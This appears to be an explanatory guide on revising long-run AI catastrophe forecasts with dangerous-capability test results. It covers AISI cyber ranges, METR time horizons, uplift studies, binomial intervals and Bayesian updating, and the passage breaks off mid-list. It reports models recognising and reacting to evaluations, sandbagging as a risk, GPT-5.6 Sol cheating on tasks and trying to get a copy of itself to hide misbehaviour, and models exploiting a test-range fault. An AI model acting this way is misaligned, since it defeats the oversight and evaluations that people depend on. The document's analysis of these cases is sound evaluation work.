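# How to combine dangerous-capability test results with long-run estimates of AI risk

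## What a test result says and what a long-run estimate says

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice grow a virus. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. A long-run estimate is a stated probability, or a reasoned judgement in words, of a severe outcome over years or decades, such as AI causing the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100. Forecasting panels, scientific committees, governments and developers produce these estimates. Some keep a standing assessment, which they revise on a schedule.

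Anyone who holds a long-run estimate of AI risk has to decide whether and how to revise it when a test result comes in. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, only if they know what the result is evidence of. This is hard to work out because a result describes one model on one set of tasks at one date, while the estimate covers everything that all AI models and the people using them might do over a long period.

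### What the tests measure

Most dangerous-capability evaluations take one of these forms:

- Question sets: evaluators put a fixed list of questions to the model, on laboratory troubleshooting for instance, and compare its score with that of human experts.
- Simulated tasks for agents: evaluators give the model tools and a goal, such as a mock network to break into, and record how far it gets on its own.
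- Human trials of uplift: researchers give some people the model and others only the usual tools, then compare what the two groups achieve.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes uplift studies as measuring how much a model actually increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. If the attacker could get just as far with a search engine, the uplift is zero, however well the model scores on test questions.

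The same idea appears throughout CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from a Washington think tank. Under its definition, an impressive skill is a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. CSIS therefore recommends that evaluators state which harm they are considering, who is attempting it, what that person already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and which human and physical obstacles remain. Most benchmarks measure only whether the model finished the task, so a reader who wants to estimate the probability of harm has to supply the other information.

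### The forms that estimates take

Some long-run estimates are judgements in words. The second and latest edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) came out on 3 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. It brings together the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI and, according to the Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), makes no specific policy recommendations. The highlights that the chair's office chose for the launch are findings stated in words rather than probabilities of catastrophe. For example, criminals actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. The report's writers also published an interim update in October 2025 and argued,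 according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report.

National risk registers are more uniform. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, gives the likelihood and potential impact of a broad range of risks to the country. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in it, including a range of cyber threats, and describes AI as accelerating the sophistication and spread of cyberattacks. AI as a danger in its own right fits this format less well. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing pressure rather than a sudden emergency.

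Developers' risk reports are an odd case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first in February 2026 to assess how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the safeguards around them. The latest, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, uses a series of claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, to reach an overall assessment, which it gives as a grade. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), records that the grade for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions where a great deal depends on it) rose from "very low" to "low".

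A risk report is about catastrophe, as a long-run estimate is, but its scope is closer to that of a test. It covers one company's models up to a set date, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) gives as 15 July 2026. A grade of "low" in such a report is not a forecast for 2050, and it is only as good as the argument supporting it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. For the August edition, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it redacted nothing.

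### The panel forecasts of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the fullest recent source of numerical estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same kinds of questions. Superforecasters are generalists whose forecasts have been highly accurate in tournaments, but the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that this record covers short time horizons.

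In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' unconditional estimates, along with forecasts that four leading AI models made in September on a similar question.

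| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute summarizes the gap in estimated risk between slow and rapid progress as roughly a factor of five. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is more than twelve. The larger gap makes sense because slow progress leaves very little time for things to go badly wrong by then.

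It would be easy to read these figures as saying that a worrying test result multiplies the risk by five. They say nothing of the kind. The condition is a whole state of the world, with AI equal to the best humans at physical as well as mental work, and no single test could establish it. Suppose, though, that some result did convince an expert that the rapid scenario was certain. Going by the medians, the expert's figure for 2100 would rise from 5% to 10%. A real result shifts the odds between the scenarios by some smaller amount, and so by this route it ought to move the estimate by much less than a doubling. (A result might also change an expert's mind about how dangerous each scenario is, which these figures do not capture.)

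One condition in the AI models' forecasts is closer in size to a piece of news. The Forecasting Research Institute had each model predict the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, six months ahead. When each model then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This figure comes from four AI systems and concerns an index of general ability, so it isn't a reliable guide to the effect of a specific test, such as one of virology. It does give a rough sense of how much smaller the revision is when the condition is six months of faster progress than expected instead of a transformed world.

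Estimates also depend heavily on how bad an event has to be before it counts. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. In MIT's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These figures look much more pessimistic than LEAP's because they are about different events. According to the survey's announcement, *New paper*, a financial loss above $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic.

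Long-run estimates also depend on who makes them. In a 2022 tournament with a similar 10% threshold, which Hadshar wrote up with the institute, superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and domain experts put it at 12%. A median also hides how much forecasts vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

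### Why a result does not convert directly into an estimate

Bengio and colleagues list evaluations of AI systems and the prediction of their downstream impact as separate research problems. Four differences separate the two.

A dangerous-capability test covers one model, while a long-run risk estimate covers all models, including those not yet built. If a developer responds to an alarming result by holding its model back, the estimate may hardly change, because competitors will probably reach the same level. Bengio and colleagues put models with publicly downloadable weights 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. By those figures, a closed model's result today also indicates what people could download within about a year, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. The result therefore matters to the estimate even if the developer holds the tested model back.

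Test conditions also differ from real-world conditions. CSIS warns that performance varies substantially with the prompts, the tools, the software around the model, the time allowed and the user's skill. A determined attacker might get more out of the model than the evaluators did, a difference known as the elicitation gap. But a real target may have defenders who notice the attack, and a mock network often has none. The International AI Safety Report also finds that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. These errors can make a score too high or too low, so a forecaster can't just add a standard safety margin to every score.

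Causing harm also takes more than ability. CSIS pictures an attacker on a ladder below a gate. The rungs are the attacker's money, expertise, materials and access. AI adds some rungs, but harm becomes feasible only at the gate. The clearest example is in biology, where CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% in the other group.) But a 153-person laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, so it doesn't show that the help was worthless. Still, the result means that the 4.7 figure shouldn't be carried over into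 an estimate of attacks, which would need further steps even after the laboratory work succeeded.

The last difference is that a test result applies to the day the evaluators ran the test, while a long-run estimate adds up the risk over every year it covers.

### From annual to cumulative risk

An annual risk is the probability that something happens in a given year, and a cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, whereas the Wave 9 figures are cumulative. Comparing the two kinds without converting one to the other is a mistake.

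If the annual risk is a constant *p*, the event fails to happen in any one year with probability 1 − *p*. It fails to happen in all of *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The cumulative risk is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1% a year for 20 years, this gives 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Adding the yearly probabilities would give 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts cases with two or more events more than once.

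Running the formula backwards on the Wave 9 medians gives the annual risk they imply. Here "by 2030" means by the end of 2030, and the risk in each later period is conditional on no catastrophe having happened before that period.

| Implied annual risk | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

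These figures are rough, since the median for each date may come from a different expert, but they don't look like a constant rate. In the rapid scenario, the annual risk starts at its higher level and halves after 2050. In the slow scenario, it more than doubles after 2030 before falling back. Extending the slow scenario's pre-2030 rate to 2050 would give less than half the experts' figure.

A constant annual rate is the wrong assumption when the source of the risk is changing, as AI capability is. A better estimate gives each year its own rate and multiplies together the chances of getting through each year. If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the total risk over six years is about 6%, compared with 0.6% if it stays at 0.1%. Better safeguards could instead make the annual risk fall over time.

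Uncertainty about the annual rate also affects the cumulative risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe every year, and a 90% chance that it carries no such risk at all. The risk for the coming year is 1%, as in the earlier example. Over 20 years, the cumulative risk is about 9% rather than 18%, because it can never exceed the 10% chance that AI is dangerous. The years are no longer independent, because each year without a catastrophe is some evidence for the harmless case, so the forecaster's estimate of the annual risk should fall a little each time.

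## What a single test result establishes about a model

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

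A forecaster needs a claim that is more informative than "the model scored 30%" but much narrower than "AI can now take over company networks," which this result doesn't support. To make that claim, the forecaster has to find out what AISI asked the model to do, what it gave the model to work with, and how it counted the attempts.

### From a score to a claim

AISI also sets models capture-the-flag challenges, in which they must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges (mock networks for practising attacks) such as The Last Ones.

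The range had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access. AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A test result also depends on the computing budget, which evaluators usually state in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so it could probably do better than 3 in 10 with a larger budget.

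Safeguards can completely change a test result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result describes what the models can do for someone who has got past them, not what an ordinary customer would get. For a long-run estimate, the result without safeguards is often more useful because downloadable models tend to catch up soon.

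A report can also accurately describe a run that isn't typical. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the run in the headline took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A test result also depends on the tools and the comparison group, which are easy to confuse. RAND, an American research organisation, gave human participants a set of capture-the-flag challenges, eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant uplift, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program through which a model can run commands itself, using Anthropic's models as of April 2026. It solved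 every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the researchers also replaced a chatbot with an agent, and a person asking for advice with a person who mostly just restarted stuck processes. Separating these effects would require running the 2025 models inside Claude Code or giving the 2026 models to people as chatbots. The result does support the practical claim that someone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges without knowing much about hacking. It doesn't measure uplift in the strict sense, because the second test had no group of people working without AI.

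### How much ten attempts can tell

Suppose that each attempt at The Last Ones is independent and has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is then

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed (120 for 3 out of 10). If *p* is 30%, exactly three successes turn up about 27% of the time. But they also turn up about 13% of the time if *p* is 15%, and 12% of the time if it is 50%. Ten attempts can't do much to tell these cases apart.

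For 3 successes out of 10, the 95% interval for *p* runs from about 7% to about 65%. At the lower limit, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10). The interval for 6 out of 10 is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier checkpoint's. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes between them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of it.

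These intervals only account for chance variation between attempts on the same network. A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would estimate the success rate to within about three percentage points, but a forecaster would still have evidence from only one network.

The chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts can matter more than the success rate per attempt. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try five times has an 83% chance of getting in at least once. At the low end of the interval, 7%, that chance is about 29%, and at the high end, 65%, it is over 99%. On a real network, though, the defenders might shut the attacker out after one failed try.

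Now suppose a model fails all ten attempts. The success rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to bound it is to find the value of *p* at which ten straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper bound at about 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The rule gives 30% for ten failures, which is slightly too high, and 3% for a hundred, which is almost exact.

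So a model that scores 0 out of 10 could still have a success rate of about a quarter, which would give an attacker using it a 78% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost roughly $50,000. A government can afford that, but AISI's pre-release tests of that model lasted only from 10 to 13 November.

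The same arithmetic works for perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 out of 12 runs, so by the same 5% standard its success rate there is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 gives at least 76%.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Nobody gets through a 32-step network attack by guessing. One genuine success is enough to show that the model has the ability under those conditions, and later failures can't undo it. They can only lower the estimate of how reliable the model is. (A multiple-choice test is different, since a model can get some answers right by luck.)

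A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also mean that the model ran out of budget, had poor tools or got stuck on something unrelated to the skill in question. For example, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure was little evidence about its skill at attacking industrial systems. The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 out of 10 attempts. The earlier result was still correct for the version tested, but anyone who had concluded from it that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range would have had to retract that conclusion, even though no new model had been released.

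A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability if the evaluators tried hard to get it to succeed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), all at AISI, measured the part of the elicitation gap that comes from giving a model too little compute. They gave models much more compute than published tests usually do and let them submit answers repeatedly. The gains below are averages across six models.

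| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
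| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These figures do not provide a standard correction. HealthBench scores barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold, while gains on the first two benchmarks were large on average and varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems.

The study shows how to judge a particular failure by plotting the score against the token budget and checking whether the curve has flattened. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so a failure there may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, which is better evidence of a real limit. However, McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or a different way of using the budget might still raise the score of a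 model whose curve looks flat.

A model's score also depends on whether it gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and about 9 when they didn't. How much feedback is realistic depends on the harm. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while someone trying to grow a virus may have to wait a long time to learn that an early step went wrong.

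Evaluators sometimes accept an elicitation gap on purpose. AISI caps each task in its narrow cyber suite at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time and estimate how fast the length of cyber task they can handle is doubling. AISI says the cap understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 failed at least some attempts at one of the suite's six longest tasks under the cap, but solved it every time once AISI removed the cap. A capped score can therefore be used to estimate a trend, but it is weak evidence that a model can't do something.

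### When the model knows that it is a test

So far this section has assumed that the model is trying to do well on the test. This is less safe to assume of models that can recognise a test. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6 in 2026, the model often said that it thought it was being evaluated. It did this so often that Apollo concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it really behaved as its developers intended.

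Apollo was testing what the model tends to do, and tests of that kind are undermined most when the model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects someone is watching, the result is little evidence of how it would behave unwatched. In a test of ability, recognition matters only if the model responds by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that completes The Last Ones has shown that it can, whether or not it knew that the network was fake.

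Sandbagging would also invalidate the calculation for ten failures, which assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model has a policy of failing tests of this kind, all ten failures have one cause, and the evaluators have learned about as much as they would have from a single attempt. Running the test 300 times wouldn't help. The evaluators would need a different kind of evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or its performance on similar tasks that it has no reason to fail.

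When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealing evidence is different from deliberately scoring low on a test, but a model that does one might do the other. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. But it added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because the model might have learned to hide them. A clean result from such a model would be weak evidence of safety unless it could also be shown that the monitoring still worked.

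### Faults in the test itself

A fault in a test can also make a success weaker evidence of capability. In Zero Energy, the models were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a badly configured router let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside, so they could reach the protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login credentials or internet access. AISI called this an unintended "position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). It plans to test future models starting both outside and inside the protected part.

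The two Astra models' perfect records are therefore strong evidence of what they can do from inside a network like this one, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the stages the models went through, since a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved their results, but it can't be right for the stage that the router let them skip.

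AISI's other caveats limit the claim further. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Although this was the hardest range AISI had built, Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure uplift, which is how much the models could help a human attacker.

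### How the scoring rule can change the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can change even when the model's behaviour stays the same. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model succeeds at in half its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and finds the length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

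GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR published a separate result for each way it considered handling the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
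|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the evaluators drop those attempts. A change like that can move the 50% point a long way because test sets contain so few long tasks. The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

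The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, while the interval around the lowest spans a factor of eight, so the choice of rule mattered more than the sampling error that the standard interval covers. The choice of rule also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. The 270-hour figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

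Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what the model has shown it can do by legitimate means, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success measures whether the model can get results by any means, but real work won't have a hidden answer key. Finding a way to the key is still some evidence of skill at breaking into things. Excluding the attempts removed all of METR's data on several of the most informative long tasks.

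METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may be sound, but a forecaster shouldn't count it as a finding of the time-horizon test.

### A template for stating a result

AISI gives a good example of a claim that is no broader than its evidence supports. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimates an 80% success rate on hacking problems that an expert would finish in 16 minutes. It limits this estimate to its own testing setup, a cap of 2.5 million tokens on each attempt, and problems similar to the ones in its suite. A forecaster also needs to know what the evaluators didn't test and what would show the claim to be wrong. The following example includes this information for the first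 Mythos Preview checkpoint, with one success and one failure.

| | The Last Ones (success) | Cooling Tower (failure) |
|---|---|---|
| What the test showed | The model can take over this network without human help. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval 7% to 65%). | The model did not complete the range. It got stuck in the office-computing sections. |
| Under what conditions | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt; access to the network at the start; no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt; no defenders |
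| What AISI did not test | Getting into the network; defended networks; how much the model helps a human attacker | Skill at attacking industrial systems, separate from the sections where the model got stuck |
| What would overturn the claim | Logs showing that the model exploited a fault in the simulation instead of carrying out the attack | One genuine success by the same checkpoint, with a larger budget or better tools |

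## Revising a long-run estimate with Bayes' rule

Once a forecaster has stated a result as a claim with conditions, Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. The rule is simplest with odds. A 10% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that the hypothesis is true for every nine that it is false. The revision then takes a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

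The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, then sees a test result that is 1.5 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 1.5 gives odds of 1/6, or a probability of about 14%. A likelihood ratio of 10 would give odds of 10/9, or a probability of about 53%.

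The forecaster has to estimate the likelihood ratio by imagining worlds that are heading for catastrophe and worlds that aren't, and judging how often each kind would produce the test result. It's easy to choose a ratio that is too high. A ratio of 10 means that if half of the worlds heading for catastrophe would produce the result, only one in twenty of the others would. Few test results differ that much between the two kinds of world, because the skills that make a model dangerous also make it useful, so companies would try to build such a model in either.

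### From a capability to a catastrophe

Forecasters can usually judge how a test result should change their view of AI progress more easily than how it should change their estimate for 2100, so they can start with the first and use it to work out the second. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 2026 panel's expert medians for 2100 (2% under slow progress, 10% under rapid progress and 5% overall) and thinks slow and rapid progress are the only two scenarios. That forecaster must give rapid progress a 37.5% chance, since 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%.

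A test result that is three times as probable under rapid progress as under slow progress raises the odds of rapid progress from 0.6 to 1.8, and so its probability from 37.5% to about 64%. The risk of catastrophe becomes 0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 2%, or about 7.1%. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 on catastrophe itself would have produced the same revision. The result is fairly strong evidence about the speed of progress but weak evidence about catastrophe, because on these figures even rapid progress usually ends without one.

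### Alarming results that everyone expected

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that AI was on course for catastrophe. If it was, she put the chance that some model would take over a simulated company network that year at 95%. If it wasn't, she still put the chance at 90%, because models had been getting better at hacking for years. Claude Mythos Preview did take over such a network in April, when it completed The Last Ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so her estimate of catastrophe should rise from 10% to about 10.5%.

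The result may still be frightening, and it may be an excellent reason to improve network security, but it does little to distinguish between her two hypotheses. A year without any such success would have been stronger evidence, because the ratio would have been 5/10 and her estimate would have fallen to about 5.3%.

The date of an event can be evidence even if the event is equally likely on both views. If she had expected the takeover in 2026 on the dangerous view and in 2029 on the other, a takeover in April 2026 would have a likelihood ratio well above 1. She should therefore write down whether and when she expects a result on each view.

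### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Before the year began, this forecaster gave the takeover a 90.5% chance overall (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 90%). She could have worked out her average revised estimate in advance:

0.905 × 10.5% + 0.095 × 5.3% = 10%

This is where she started, and it isn't a coincidence. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the result, then

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* | not *C*)

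where P(*U* | *C*) means the probability of *U* given *C*. The estimate she holds now is the average of the estimates she might hold later, each weighted by its probability. Her expected revision is therefore zero. If she finds that she expects to be more worried next year, on average, she should be more worried already.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, applies this to himself and his readers in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He argues that many people accept the arguments for AI risk in the abstract but don't feel them, and that they will become much more worried when they see powerful systems. But they already expect those systems to arrive, so if seeing one would change their estimate, expecting to see one should have changed it already. He advises readers to imagine the future evidence vividly and ask how they would react to it, so that they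 can react now.

However, the later reaction could be the mistaken one. A vivid demonstration can make people overestimate a risk, and a forecaster who expects to overreact doesn't have to raise their estimate now. The averaging rule shows only that the present estimate and the predicted reaction are inconsistent, so the forecaster still has to decide which to correct.

The rule also limits how likely a low estimate is to become a high one. The chance of ever reaching a higher estimate can't exceed the present estimate divided by the higher one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%. Similarly, someone who puts the risk at 1% but thinks the next few years are quite likely to bring them to 20% is being inconsistent, since the chance of that can't exceed 5%.

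An average of zero doesn't mean that rises and falls are equally likely. Take a sceptic at 1% who sees a 5% chance of news that would raise the estimate to 10%. Without that news, the estimate must fall to about 0.5%. Nineteen times out of twenty, then, this person's estimate should drift down, and a long quiet period followed by one large jump would be perfectly consistent. (Researchers can also test whether a long record of revisions moves more than the rule allows.)

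### Counting the same evidence twice

If a model passes two tests, it is tempting to multiply the two likelihood ratios. This is correct only if the results are independent once the forecaster has assumed the hypothesis true, and again once she has assumed it false. Otherwise the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

joint ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given that A has happened

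Dangerous-capability tests rarely meet the condition for simple multiplication, because several tests often measure the same skill. Suppose the skill is carrying out long cyberattacks without help, and models have it in 80% of worlds heading for catastrophe and 40% of other worlds. Also assume that a model passes any given test 90% of the time if it has the skill and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

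The probability of a single pass is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% in the first set of worlds and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% in the second, so the likelihood ratio is 74 / 42 ≈ 1.76. The table starts from a 10% estimate.

| Tests passed | Ratio if multiplied | Estimate | Correct ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 16% | 1.76 | 16% |
| 2 | 3.10 | 26% | 1.97 | 18% |
| 10 | 288 | 97% | 2.00 | 18% |

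After two passes the forecaster is nearly sure that the model has the skill, so further passes should barely change her estimate. The correct ratio can't go above 2, which is what she would use if she knew for certain that the model had the skill. If she had simply multiplied the ratios from each pass, she would have concluded that catastrophe was almost inevitable because several evaluators had found that one model was good at hacking.

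A similar limit applies to failures. If there is a 20% chance that a capable model would deliberately fail every attempt, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model lacking the ability cannot exceed 5, however many times it fails.

Forecasters' own answers show how badly multiplication can go wrong. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked superforecasters how four events would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100:

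- AI systems shut many people out of their money, their vote or other basic freedoms.
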